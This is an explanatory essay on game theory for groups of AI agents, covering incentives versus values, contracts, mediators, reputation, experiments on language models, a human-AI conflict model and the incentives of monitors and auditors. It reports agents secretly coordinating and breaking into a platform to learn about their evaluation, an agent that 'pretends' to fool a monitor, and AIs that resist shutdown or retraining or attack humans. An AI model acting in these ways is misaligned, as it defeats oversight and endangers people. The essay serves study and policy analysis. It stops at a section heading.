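# Changing incentives or changing values: what decides which strategies win among AI agents

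## Incentives, values and the meaning of a dominant strategy

An AI agent is a program, now usually a large language model with tools and a memory, that works on a task over many steps. Companies now run agents in groups, where they trade, negotiate, divide up work and compete. How a group behaves depends on more than the character of its members. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) begins with an incident from July 2026. OpenAI had meant about 1,200 agents to take a cybersecurity evaluation separately, but the agents found a way to message each other and began to share out tasks. About 700 of them took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to learn more about the evaluation system. As Törnberg points out, social scientists have long known that the same population can behave very differently under different rules.

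Someone who wants to steer a group of AI agents can change the agents' *values* or the *incentive structure* around them. An agent's values are what it pursues for its own sake, or the stable dispositions that make it act as if it did. The incentive structure is the set of rules that link actions to gains and losses, such as rewards, penalties, contracts and the chance that somebody is watching. In a small enough game, one can calculate whether changing the incentives alone changes which strategies win.

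### The prisoner's dilemma

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation had two colleagues play the prisoner's dilemma a hundred times in a row in early 1950. Albert Tucker supplied the story of two prisoners, each of whom does better by confessing, whatever the other does. The numbers below come from *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which uses them to test language models. Agent A picks a row and agent B picks a column, once, each without seeing the other's choice. Each cell lists A's points first.

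| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **A defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

The numbers are *payoffs*. A payoff is what an agent gains or loses from an outcome, measured by the agent's own goals or by the process that selects it. A *strategy* is a rule for what an agent does in each situation it may meet. When the agents move only once and at the same time, a strategy is just the choice to cooperate or defect.

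If B cooperates, A gets 2 by cooperating and 3 by defecting. If B defects, A gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Defection is better by 1 in both cases, so A doesn't need to guess what B will do. A strategy is *dominant* if it does at least as well as every alternative whatever the others do, and *strictly dominant* if it always does better. Here defection is strictly dominant for both agents, so both defect and get 1 each, although they would get 2 each if both cooperated.

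Mutual defection is also the game's only *equilibrium*, a set of strategies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because either agent could raise its score from 2 to 3 by defecting. Game theorists call this a *social dilemma*: each agent gains by not cooperating, though all would be better off if all cooperated. Cooperating lowers an agent's own score by 1 point and raises the other agent's by 2, and everything that follows comes from these two numbers.

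Tewolde and colleagues tested six language models on this game and three other social dilemmas. The recent models consistently defected, most often every time. Only the older GPT-4o still cooperated about half the time in most of the games. The researchers had instructed every model to maximise its own points, so the result is evidence that the models can find the dominant move when points are the goal. It is much weaker evidence of what they would pursue without that instruction.

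### Two ways to make cooperation pay

If defection carries a penalty, an agent that maximises its average payoff considers the *expected* penalty, which is the size of the penalty multiplied by the chance that it is imposed. Defecting gains exactly 1 point whatever the other agent does, so any expected penalty above 1 makes cooperation strictly dominant. At exactly 1, the agent is indifferent. If a monitor catches one defection in four, the fine therefore has to exceed 4 points. Whether the monitor has any incentive to check is a separate problem.

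Neither agent has become kinder. Chai (2026), in *Alignment as Institutional Design*, describes institutions in general as working this way, by changing an agent's "cost structure" and leaving its preferences alone. In Chai's example, a property right makes theft more expensive than trade without making people less greedy.

The other route keeps the rules the same and changes what the agent values. If A values each of B's points at *w* times one of its own, then *w* = 0 means A is indifferent to B's points, and *w* = 1 means it cares about them as much as its own. The table below shows what each outcome is worth to A under the original rules, under an expected penalty of 1.5, and with the weight instead of the penalty.

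| A's move | B's move | Original payoff | Expected penalty of 1.5 | Weight *w* on B's points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Cooperate | 2 | 2 | 2 + 2*w* |
| Defect | Cooperate | 3 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Cooperate | Defect | 0 | 0 | 3*w* |
| Defect | Defect | 1 | −0.5 | 1 + *w* |

Against a cooperator, the weighted agent prefers to cooperate when 2 + 2*w* is more than 3, which means *w* is above one half. Against a defector, it prefers to cooperate when 3*w* is more than 1 + *w*, which gives the same threshold. Cooperation is therefore strictly dominant for this agent when *w* is above one half, even with no penalty for defecting. The threshold is one half because cooperating takes 1 point from the agent and gives 2 to the other player, so it is worthwhile for any agent that values the other's points at more than half its own.

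Apt and Schäfer (2011), in *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*, reach the same threshold in another form. They add a multiple of all players' total payoff to each player's own payoff, and find the smallest multiple that makes the best collective outcome an equilibrium. For the prisoner's dilemma, that multiple is 1. Each player then counts their own points twice and the other player's once, which gives the other player's points a relative weight of one half.

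Their formula can also be read as a rule for dividing points, which blurs the line between changing incentives and changing values. Apt and Schäfer show that a designer could divide the existing points in these proportions. In this game, each agent would keep two thirds of its own points and receive a third of the other's. In *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) develop this idea as a contract between agents that care only about their own rewards, and distinguish it from altruism. If A and B each commit to giving the other slightly more than a third of their points, cooperation becomes strictly dominant for both.

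The same extra term in an agent's payoff can therefore represent either a contract or concern for others. A contract adds the term from outside, so someone has to enforce it, and its effect ends when it lapses. If the agent really cares about others, the term is part of its own values and carries over into later games, including those no contract covers.

A penalty applies to every agent under the rule, whereas a weight changes only the agent that has it. If A has a weight of 0.6 and B has none, A cooperates, B still defects, and A gets 0 points while B gets 3. *Conditions for Altruistic Perversity in Two-Strategy Population Games* (2024) proves more generally that, in large populations, the selfish agents in a prisoner's dilemma keep defecting whatever the altruists do. In the game above, the altruist raises the total from 2 points to 3. With other payoffs, altruists may not raise the total,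 and in one of the paper's examples their presence leaves the population 20% worse off.

It is also not enough for every agent to have good values. Two agents that both want the highest total payoff can still choose incompatible moves. The survey *Multi-level Value Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2025) warns that such game-theoretic problems can make a system fail even when its agents share the right values.

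The penalty leaves agents' values unchanged, but it too has a weakness, because a fine in points does not deter an agent that does not care about points. Tewolde and colleagues state that the payoffs must capture everything the agent cares about for the game to be a real dilemma. By that standard, an agent with a weight above one half was never in a prisoner's dilemma. A designer can therefore use a penalty without changing agents' values, but cannot count on it to work whatever those values are. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) takes up the harder case, in which the designer knows neither what the agents want nor what they can do.

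### What "dominant" can mean

A strategy is dominant only if it is an agent's best choice whatever the other agents do, and writers on AI sometimes claim dominance when they have shown something weaker. *Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) proposes to govern groups of agents through monitoring and sanctions, so that compliance becomes "each agent's dominant strategy". Its proof starts from the best collective outcome and penalizes any agent that departs from it by more than the agent could gain, so no agent benefits from departing alone. This shows that the outcome is an equilibrium, but not that compliance is dominant, because the proof covers only the case in which everybody else complies.

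In the table above, defecting gains an agent 1 against cooperators and defectors alike, so an expected penalty above 1 makes mutual cooperation an equilibrium and also makes cooperation dominant. If mutual defection instead gives each agent 1.5, the game is still a prisoner's dilemma, but an expected penalty of 1.2 no longer makes cooperation dominant. An agent facing a cooperator gets 2 by cooperating and 1.8 by defecting, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium, as the proof requires. But an agent facing a defector gets 0 by cooperating and 0.3 by defecting, so mutual defection is also an equilibrium, and a pair that starts there will stay because neither agent gains by switching alone. To make cooperation dominant, the expected penalty must exceed the largest gain from defecting in *any* situation, which here is 1.5.

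People also call a strategy dominant when most of a population uses it, but *prevalent* is the better word for that. Driving on the right is prevalent in France but not dominant, because it is the better choice only as long as other drivers do the same. Tewolde and colleagues produced a similar case with language models when they repeated their games over many rounds and simulated a population in which the higher-scoring models gained share. Average payoffs rose to about 99% of the way from the payoff for universal defection to the payoff for full cooperation. Yet universal defection remained an equilibrium of the repeated games, so cooperation had become prevalent without becoming dominant. A strategy can also be dominant without being prevalent, as when GPT-4o cooperates half the time in a one-shot game where defection is strictly dominant for an agent that seeks points.

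*Domination*, by contrast, is a relation in which one party has the power to make another worse off at its own discretion, without an effective check. *Does a Mugger Dominate?* quotes the philosopher Philip Pettit, who defines it as a capacity to interfere, on an arbitrary basis, in choices that the other is in a position to make. The powerful party need not use this capacity to dominate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on domination adds that it comes in degrees and does not require total power. Domination is relevant to the penalty of 1.5 because somebody has to hold the power to impose it. The table may show the same cooperation whether the penalty comes from a published rule with a right of appeal or from an operator who fines whichever agents it dislikes, but only the operator dominates anyone.

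### Three ways an incentive can act

Suppose an operator introduces that penalty and the defections stop. The record of moves does not show why.

The agents may have read the new rule and chosen differently without changing their aims. If so, they will defect again when the penalty is removed. Chai has this case in mind, and most of game theory assumes it.

The penalty may have changed the agents. Reinforcement learning is a training method that makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned a reward. The training process uses the penalty to adjust the model's internal parameters, and the model need not consider the penalty at all. A model that cooperates after this training may care about the other agent's points, or it may have learned to avoid penalties or to cooperate out of something like habit. All of these look the same while the penalty stays in place. But *Clarifying the role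 of the behavioral selection model* says that identical behaviour in training can lead to radically different outcomes in deployment, depending on what motivated it.

Or perhaps the population changed although no individual agent did. If the operator copies the agents with high scores and retires the rest, a penalty on defection will gradually fill the population with cooperators, even if none of the agents can learn. *Selection Effects in Constitutional Law* (Vermeule, 2004) discusses this effect in human institutions, contrasting rules that act on current officeholders with rules that affect who comes to hold office. One example is the right to sue officials who violate citizens' rights. The threat of a lawsuit may restrain officials already in post, and it may also deter candidates who intend to violate rights, because they can expect to pay damages far more often than other candidates.

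A penalty clearly leaves values unchanged only when an agent reads the rule and recalculates its best option. Training may change the agent's values, and selection changes which values are common even though each agent keeps its own. A single penalty can work in all three ways. A language model may respond to a rule in its instructions today, its developer may train it on the results next month, and customers may stop using models that keep getting fined.

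### Rules or character

David Hume wrote in 1741 that in designing a constitution "every man ought to be supposed a knave". Vermeule treats this maxim as the root of incentive-based thinking about government, though he doubts that Hume fully believed it. Pierucci and colleagues apply the same idea to AI. They argue that training cannot guarantee what a model will pursue, so institutions should make good behaviour the best response "regardless of internal preferences". The opposing view is that behaviour must ultimately rest on character, because no set of rules covers everything. Many people have wanted both. In his 1984 book on cooperation, Robert Axelrod recommends changing the payoffs, as laws against theft do (in a passage reproduced on the website Quotewise), and teaching people to care about the welfare of others (in a line quoted by Apt and Schäfer).

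Adding a third move to the table shows the case for character. The expected penalty of 1.5 on defection stays, but an agent can now *pretend*, which has the same effects as defecting but looks like cooperation to the monitor. Pretending earns 3 against a cooperator and 1 against a defector, with no fine, so it beats cooperation whatever the other agent does, and the dilemma returns. Törnberg warns more generally that stronger incentives may produce only superficial compliance. An agent with a weight above one half would refuse to pretend for the same reason that it refuses to defect, because it minds the other agent's loss rather than the fine. But the weight is hard to verify in a model. An agent that has cooperated in every round so far may have a weight of 0.9, or it may have a weight of zero and not yet know that pretending is possible.

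## Changing the payoffs: contracts, mediators, reputation and repeated dealings

It is hard to verify how much an agent cares about others, but anyone can calculate how a rule changes the payoffs. A fine is the simplest such rule, but it requires an authority that can impose it. Tewolde and colleagues compare four other arrangements: contracts, mediators, repeated play and reputation. All four leave the original moves available, so an agent can still defect, and none adds points to the game. They differ in how reliably they make cooperation worthwhile, and the prisoner's dilemma is simple enough to show the difference.

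### Contracts

Suppose the two agents sign a contract before they move. If one defects and the other cooperates, the defector owes the cooperator 1.5 points.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2, 2 | 1.5, 1.5 |
| **A defects** | 1.5, 1.5 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 2 by cooperating and 1.5 by defecting. If B defects, A gets 1.5 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. So cooperation is now strictly dominant. Any expected payment above 1 has this effect, as any expected fine above 1 did. But a cooperator who meets a defector gets 1.5 under the contract and would still get 0 under a fine.

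However, both agents have to sign. Signing raises an agent's payoff from 1 to 2 if the other signs too and changes nothing if the other refuses, so both refusing is also an equilibrium. Having each player commit to payments on its own instead will not produce cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, according to a 2005 result by Jackson and Wilkie that Tewolde and colleagues cite.

Outside a toy game, agents would have to write the contract themselves, and one side often has to do its part long before the other. Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) study this in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, using a board game played by language models. Two agents cross a board of red and blue squares, and each step uses up a chip of the square's colour. One agent starts with red chips and the other with blue. An agent that reaches the goal gets 20 points plus 5 for every chip it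 has left, and one that fails gets nothing. In one version, an agent can promise to spend its own chips on its partner's later steps, but nothing enforces the promise once its partner has helped it.

Wyse and colleagues then add contracts. One type uses a program to transfer the promised chips automatically, and an agent that lacks the chips loses its whole score. Another type leaves the agreement in ordinary language, and a separate language model rereads the negotiation at every turn to determine whether the deal covers the move. The researchers find that contracts can produce more cooperation than ordinary trading does.

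The agents did poorly on boards where only one of them needed help. The stronger agent loses 5 points for every chip it uses to help its partner, so it has no selfish reason to help without getting something in return. A third type of contract addresses this by letting the weaker agent pledge up to 20 of the points it will earn at the goal.

### Mediators

A mediator is a third party that moves on behalf of any agent that asks it to, following a plan that everyone can read in advance. Suppose it cooperates for both agents if both delegate, and defects for an agent that delegates alone. A's payoffs are then:

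| A's choice | B delegates | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Delegate** | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| **Cooperate** | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **Defect** | 1 | 3 | 1 |

Delegating is never worse than defecting, and it is better when B delegates too. Game theorists call such a strategy *weakly dominant*. This advantage depends on how the mediator treats an agent that delegates alone. If the mediator cooperated for every agent that delegated, delegating would be the same as cooperating, and B could defect and take 3 points.

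Mediation involves no payments or fines, but the agents do have to trust the mediator to follow its plan. Its weakness is that an agent that expects the other to defect gets 1 whether it delegates or defects, as the last column shows, so a pair that starts out defecting has no reason to change.

### Repeated play

Agents that expect to meet again can sometimes cooperate without a third party. Suppose that after each round there is a fixed chance *d* of another, and that both agents follow a rule called *grim trigger*: cooperate until the other defects, then defect for good. An agent that defects gains 1 point now but loses 1 point in every later round, because each agent then gets 1 point instead of 2. The expected number of later rounds is *d*/(1 − *d*), so defecting brings no net gain if that number is at least 1, or *d* is at least one half. In the main experiments of Tewolde and colleagues,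 *d* is 0.8. Four more rounds follow on average, so a defector gives up 4 points to gain 1.

Repeated dealings can sustain cooperation only if the agents don't know which round is the last. If they knew, they would both defect in that round, because they couldn't be punished later. They would then have no reason to cooperate in the second-to-last round either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

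Permanent defection is also an equilibrium, no matter how likely another round is, because an agent that cooperates against one that always defects gets 0 in each round instead of 1.

### Reputation

If partners change every round, the victim of a defection may never meet the defector again, so other agents have to do the punishing, and they need records to do it. If A defects on B, and C then meets A, C can see A's record and defect in return. C loses nothing in that round, because defecting always earns 1 point more than cooperating. But C now has a defection on its own record, and if D meets C next and sees only that C defected, D may punish C. C can foresee this and may cooperate with A to keep its own record clean, which leaves A's original defection unpunished.

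D therefore needs to know whom C was facing. Under the rule game theorists call *standing*, an agent loses its good standing only by defecting on a partner in good standing, so C's defection on A does not count against it. To apply the rule, D has to know A's record as well as C's, and perhaps the records of A's earlier partners. Tewolde and colleagues prove that when agents have complete information of this kind and the chance of further rounds is high enough, cooperation is an equilibrium in which agents would want to carry out their punishments. If agents see only their partner's own past games, the researchers prove only that cooperation can still be an equilibrium, and agents may not want to carry out the punishments they threaten.

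### When cooperation is one equilibrium among several

| Mechanism | Status of cooperation | Can universal defection persist? |
|---|---|---|
| Contract that both have signed | Strictly dominant if the payment exceeds 1 | No |
| Contract on offer | Signing pays if the other signs | Yes, if both refuse |
| Mediator | Delegating is weakly dominant | Yes |
| Repeated play | An equilibrium if the chance of another round is at least one half | Yes |
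| Reputation | An equilibrium if further rounds are likely enough | Yes |

Tewolde and colleagues prove a general theorem behind this table. If a game has an equilibrium and another outcome that every player would prefer, then under each of the four mechanisms there is an equilibrium that gives the players the payoffs of the better outcome. Repeated play and reputation also need a high enough chance of another round, and reputation needs the fuller records. The theorem does not guarantee that the players will reach this better equilibrium. Universal defection, with everybody turning down any contract, remains an equilibrium under all four.

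An agent with a signed contract doesn't have to guess what the other will do. Under repeated play it still does, and whether it should cooperate depends on how confident it is that the other will too. Suppose A and B can each either play grim trigger or always defect. If B always defects, A loses 1 point in the first round by playing grim trigger instead of defecting. If B plays grim trigger, A gains *d*/(1 − *d*) − 1 points by playing it too. A therefore does better with grim trigger if it thinks the chance that B plays it is above (1 − *d*)/*d*. That threshold is 25% when *d* is 0.8 and 67% when *d* is 0.6. When *d* is 0.5, A would have to be certain. A designer who cannot make cooperation dominant can still make it less risky by making future dealings more likely.

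### Language models under the four mechanisms

On paper, all four mechanisms can sustain full cooperation. To see how much of it language models achieve, Tewolde and colleagues tried the mechanisms on their six models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, a small Qwen3 model and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with reasoning and one without. The three games besides the prisoner's dilemma were these:

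- In the *public goods game*, three players each choose whether to put a point into a common pool. The pool grows by half and all three share it equally, so a contributor gets back only half of its own point.
- In the *traveler's dilemma*, two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5. If the prices match, both sellers earn that amount. Otherwise the cheaper seller earns its own price plus 2, and the other earns the cheaper price minus 2.
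- In the *trust game*, one player decides whether to invest more money with another, who decides at the same time whether to share the returns.

The researchers gave the moves neutral labels so that the models could not simply recognise a famous game. They ran every combination of models three times, except in the reputation games, where partners rotated. In the contract and mediation games, each model drafted a proposal, the group voted, and the players then decided whether to use the winning proposal. The experiments produced more than 50,000 decisions.

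The table shows average payoffs on a common scale, where 0% is the payoff from universal defection and 100% is the payoff from full cooperation. The last column shows the average after simulated selection for higher-scoring models.

| Mechanism | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's dilemma | Trust | Average | After selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 3% | 6% | 9% | 7% | 2% |
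| Reputation, including partners' earlier partners | 36% | 10% | 2% | 43% | 23% | – |
| Reputation, partner's own games only | 41% | 17% | 4% | 67% | 32% | – |
| Repeated play | 77% | 33% | 36% | 89% | 59% | 99% |
| Mediator | 83% | 47% | 67% | 81% | 70% | 100% |
| Contract | 84% | 88% | 71% | 78% | 80% | 100% |

Contracts helped most. The models were good at drafting them. In the public goods game, 94% of the proposed contracts would have made cooperation at least weakly dominant, as would 81% in the prisoner's dilemma. One good draft is enough for the whole group, and after the players had accepted it, the remaining choice was easy. Mediators helped less, mainly because GPT-4o and the Qwen model often failed to delegate even when delegating was their best move.

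Cooperation averaged 59% when the same players kept meeting, but only 32% or 23% when partners rotated. Most models punished defection, defecting 80–100% of the time on a partner that had just defected. But they did not reward cooperation, and cooperated less with a partner that had cooperated in the last round than with one that had no record.

Giving the models more information also made matters worse, although in theory reputation depends on it. So did raising the chance of another round, which should make a good reputation more valuable. In the prisoner's dilemma, when the models saw records of only their partner's own games, raising that chance from 0.7 to 0.9 cut the average from 54% to 32%. The researchers suspect that the models handle long histories badly. Whatever the cause, a proof that cooperation is an equilibrium did not reliably predict whether these models would reach it.

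Without a mechanism, the simulated selection pressure drove out the more cooperative models, especially GPT-4o, and the average fell from 7% to 2%. With contracts, mediators or repeated play, it drove out the models that handled the mechanism badly, and cooperation became almost universal. In one run of the public goods game with contracts, the Qwen model started with the second-best score and finished with the second-worst as the population changed. But the simulation only changes the shares of six existing models, none of which was built to exploit the others. Tewolde and colleagues leave open how well the mechanisms would work against agents trained to do so.

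The models' stated reasons are consistent with the idea that incentives can change strategies without changing aims. The researchers had GPT-5.2 sort the written reasoning into 15 categories (the Gemini version without reasoning gave none). Under every mechanism, the most common reasons for cooperating were the model's own payoff and the search for an equilibrium. Concern for the total payoff hardly appeared in the games without a mechanism. Under repeated play and reputation, the models also wrote about influencing their partners and about trust. Written reasoning is an imperfect record of why a model acts as it does. Still, the same instruction to maximise points accompanied defection under one set of rules and cooperation under another.

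High cooperation scores can hide unfairness and collusion. Contracts shift points between players, not always fairly. The Gemini version without reasoning averaged more points than full cooperation would have given it, while Claude averaged 0.85 in the public goods game, below the 1 point each player gets when everyone defects, though Claude's results there varied widely from run to run. Tewolde and colleagues raise the problem of collusion themselves. In their traveler's dilemma, the players are sellers who "cooperate" by both keeping their prices high, and the payoff table leaves out their customers.

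### Trade between humans and AIs

In all these games, somebody outside could enforce the contract, and no player could destroy another. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, consider a case where nobody outside can enforce a contract and one player could destroy the other. They imagine AI systems of roughly human ability whose goals conflict with ours, and treat humans and AIs as two players. Under current law, an AI is its owner's property. An owner whose AI pursues the wrong goals has good reason to shut it down or retrain it, and the AI has reason to prevent that. Each player can either ignore the other or attack it, which Salib and Goldstein define as any attempt to permanently stop the other from pursuing its goals.

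| | AIs attack | AIs ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **Humans ignore** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

This is another prisoner's dilemma, with attack as the strictly dominant strategy. The exact payoffs are arbitrary, but their order reflects assumptions, chiefly that striking first is an advantage and that war destroys a great deal. Salib and Goldstein argue that threatening the AIs with penalties would not help, because an AI that already expects humans to shut it down has nothing more to lose.

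One option is to give AIs a right not to be deleted or reprogrammed. Humans could still make the AIs work for them, and the AIs could obey or attack.

| | AIs attack | AIs obey |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans exploit** | 1,000, 1,000 | 3,500, 1,500 |
| **Humans ignore** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

The only equilibrium is now for humans to exploit and AIs to obey, which is better for both than war. But this equilibrium is fragile. The right works by moving 1,500 points from humans to AIs, and if a one-sided attack had been worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, no transfer would work. The AIs would need more than 1,000 points to prefer obedience, which would leave humans with less than the 3,000 they could get by leaving the AIs alone. Humans also give something up every day that they honour such a right, so the AIs would have reason to doubt that it will last.

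Salib and Goldstein propose instead that AIs should be able to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as companies can. A treaty not to attack would be worthless, since no court would be left to hear the case after a successful attack. But courts can enforce ordinary sales. The next table gives the payoffs from a single sale, with the buyer's first.

| Outcome | Without an enforceable contract | With one |
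|---|---|---|
| Buyer pays, seller delivers | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| Buyer doesn't pay, seller delivers | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |
| Buyer pays, seller doesn't deliver | 0, 5 | 2, 2 |
| Neither performs | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

Damages make honest dealing strictly dominant, just as the payment of 1.5 did. But 3 points from a sale are nothing beside 5,000 from an attack. Salib and Goldstein's answer is that two parties can attack only once and can trade indefinitely. After 1,667 sales at 3 points each, both sides have earned more than 5,000, and the game becomes:

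| | AIs attack | AIs trade |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **Humans trade** | 0, 5,000 | over 5,000, over 5,000 |

With Salib and Goldstein's own payoffs, this does not make cooperation the dominant strategy, though they write that it can. A side that expects an attack still gets 1,000 by attacking and 0 by trading, so mutual attack remains an equilibrium. The contract makes honesty dominant within each sale, but it only makes peace possible in the larger game.

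The more each side stands to gain from peaceful trade, the less confident it needs to be that the other will trade too. If trade will bring each side 6,000 in total, trading is the better choice only when the other side is more than 50% likely to trade. The threshold falls to 17% at 10,000 and rises to nearly 100% just above 5,000.

Some evidence from human conflicts suggests that trade promotes peace. Salib and Goldstein cite a finding that Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious violence today, and a randomised trial in which Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. The model, however, is about the temptation to wipe out the other side and keep everything, which nobody in either case could expect to do.

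### Whether the trade would last

The figure of 1,667 sales holds only if points earned far in the future count as much as points today. Discounting the future raises the number of sales needed, as Salib and Goldstein suggest, but with a steep enough discount no number is enough. If every sale has some chance of being the last, the expected total has a ceiling. At 3 points per sale, that ceiling is above 5,000 only if the chance is below 0.06%. At one sale a week, the yearly risk of a breakdown would have to stay under about 3%. At one a day, it could be as high as 20%, and many sales running side by side would relax the condition further. Salib and Goldstein's model also gives an attacker 5,000 points in total whenever it attacks. If an attacker instead keeps what it has already earned, only the trade still to come gives it a reason not to attack.

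Peace therefore depends on each side expecting the other to stay useful, and a much stronger AI might have no use for people. Salib and Goldstein accept this for systems that could reliably overpower humanity, and limit their argument to weaker ones. But they think trade could survive longer than many expect, because of *comparative advantage*. In their example, a tax lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could do her own tax return in half an hour, but she hires an accountant for $300 because her half hour is worth $500. Similarly, an AI that is short of computer chips might pay humans to maintain its servers, even if it could do the job better itself, so that it can use its computation for more valuable work.

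This works only if human workers do not consume whatever the AI is short of. People don't need AI chips to live, but they do need energy. Salib and Goldstein write that an AI short of energy would do better to seize the world's power supply and "let humans starve in the dark". Comparative advantage explains why an AI might prefer hiring people to doing the work itself, but it does not show that the wages would be high, or that the AI would gain more from trading than from taking what people own.

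Promises made to the AI are also hard to guarantee, because human courts would enforce its contracts and a legislature that grants rights can repeal them. Salib and Goldstein reply that humans would lose a profitable trade by repealing those rights. Governments could tax foreign companies into ruin, for instance, but few do, even though those companies can't vote. The reply is reasonable while the trade is profitable, but it gives an AI little assurance if humans later find a cheaper supplier, such as a newer AI with more convenient goals.

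Humans would have a similar worry about an AI that was growing stronger, and might be tempted to attack while they still could. For that reason, Salib and Goldstein would not give AIs every right that people have. They think rights to self-improvement, reproduction and privacy would probably make humans less safe, because an AI could use them to become much more powerful or to hide how powerful it already was.

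## Monitoring and the incentives of the monitor

A penalty works only if somebody finds out what the agent did. The analysis of fines in the prisoner's dilemma assumed that a monitor would do this. But every check takes time or money, and a monitor that keeps finding nothing has less and less reason to keep checking.

### Becker's model of crime

*Crime and Punishment* (Becker 1974, first published in 1968) treats crime as an ordinary choice. People commit an offence if they expect more from it than from the best other use of their time. Someone who cares only about the average result commits the offence when the gain exceeds the chance of detection times the penalty. The same condition applies to defection in the prisoner's dilemma.

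Becker writes that criminals differ from other people in their benefits and costs, not in their "basic motivation". He still leaves some room for character, because one of the variables in his model is a person's willingness to break the law, which he says education might lower.

The model also has something to say about the cheapest way to deter. Catching people requires police and courts, while a fine costs society almost nothing, since the money only changes hands. Suppose the police catch one offender in four and fine them 4 points. If they catch one in 400 and fine them 400, the expected fine is the same and most of the police can go home. Becker concludes that unless offenders enjoy risk, the cheapest policy is to catch almost nobody and punish those few very heavily. (He also reports a common view among judges that certainty deters more than severity. In his model that would mean offenders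 do enjoy risk.)

Becker assumes that society can set the chance of detection directly. He does not ask whether police would still patrol once the threat of punishment had deterred everyone from crime. The advice to raise penalties and check less often is still tempting for AI developers, who can raise a training penalty by editing one number, whereas a careful audit may take an expert an afternoon.

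### The solver and the auditor

*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) treats the monitor as a second player. One AI agent, the *solver*, answers a question. It can misbehave, for instance by making up a confident answer when it doesn't know. Another agent, the *auditor*, decides whether to send the answer for a thorough check, which might be a set of tests, a human judge or a debate between models. We assume for now that the check is always right.

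In this example, a solver that behaves scores zero. Misbehaving gains it 1 point, but if it is caught it scores 4 points less than if it passes. The auditor earns 10 points for catching a bad answer. It loses 2 points for every audit, and another 2 if the answer turns out to be fine. Each cell below lists the solver's points first.

| | Auditor checks | Auditor doesn't check |
|---|---|---|
| **Solver behaves** | 0, −4 | 0, 0 |
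| **Solver misbehaves** | −3, 8 | 1, 0 |

In the top right cell, the outcome a designer would like, the solver behaves and the auditor doesn't check. The solver can then gain 1 by misbehaving. If it does, the auditor gains 8 by checking. The solver then gains 3 by behaving again, and the auditor gains 4 by no longer checking, which returns them to the top right cell. In every cell, one player would gain by switching, so the game has no equilibrium in which each player sticks to one action. Neither player has a dominant strategy either.

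Agarwal and colleagues express the two temptations as margins. The solver's *deterrence margin* is how much it gains on average by behaving:

audit rate × gap between passing and getting caught − gain from misbehaving

Here that is 4 × the audit rate − 1, which is positive when the auditor checks more than a quarter of the answers. The *audit margin* is what the auditor earns from one more check:

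catch reward − audit cost − alignment rate × (catch reward + false-positive cost)

The alignment rate is the share of answers on which the solver behaves well, so the margin is 8 − 12 × that share. The margin turns negative, making auditing unprofitable, once the solver behaves well on more than two thirds of answers. Without auditing, the solver no longer profits from behaving well.

The only equilibrium is a *mixed* one, in which both players act at random, at rates that set both margins to zero:

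alignment rate = (catch reward − audit cost) / (catch reward + false-positive cost) = 8/12 ≈ 67%

audit rate = gain from misbehaving / gap = 1/4 = 25%

The solver's payoff gap between passing and getting caught does not appear in the formula for the alignment rate. If the designer doubles the gap to 8, the auditor checks half as often and the solver misbehaves as much as before. This is because the solver's behaviour has to leave the auditor indifferent between checking and not checking, and the auditor's payoff does not depend on how much the solver loses when caught. The table shows the effects of some other changes. Its last column gives the share of all answers that are bad and unchecked.

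| Change | Solver behaves | Auditor checks | Bad and unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 25% | 25% |
| Gap doubled to 8 | 67% | 12.5% | 29% |
| Solver's gain halved to 0.5 | 67% | 12.5% | 29% |
| Audit cost halved to 1 | 75% | 25% | 19% |
| Catch reward raised to 22 | 83% | 25% | 12.5% |

So the harsher penalty makes things slightly worse, because more of the bad answers go undetected. Making audits use fewer resources or increasing the reward for catches helps, but only to a limited extent. To reach 95% good behaviour with the same resources per audit, the designer would have to award 78 points per catch.

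Halving the solver's gain from misbehaving amounts to giving it better values. Like the harsher penalty, this fails because the auditor then audits less. The pair can stay in the top right cell only if the solver gains nothing from misbehaving. If the solver disliked misbehaving, which Agarwal and colleagues' model does not allow for, it would behave even without an auditor. Better values that still leave the solver some gain from misbehaving reduce auditing but do not improve the answers, at least when the auditor knows about them and adjusts.

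All of this assumes that the solver's gain is above zero but below the gap, that the auditor gains more from a catch than it loses by auditing, and that it loses something by checking a good answer. If the solver's gain exceeds the gap, the solver misbehaves even when it is always audited. If the auditor loses more by auditing than it gains from a catch, it never audits and the solver always misbehaves. If the auditor lost nothing by checking good answers, it could check everything and the solver would always behave.

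### Does a higher penalty really change nothing?

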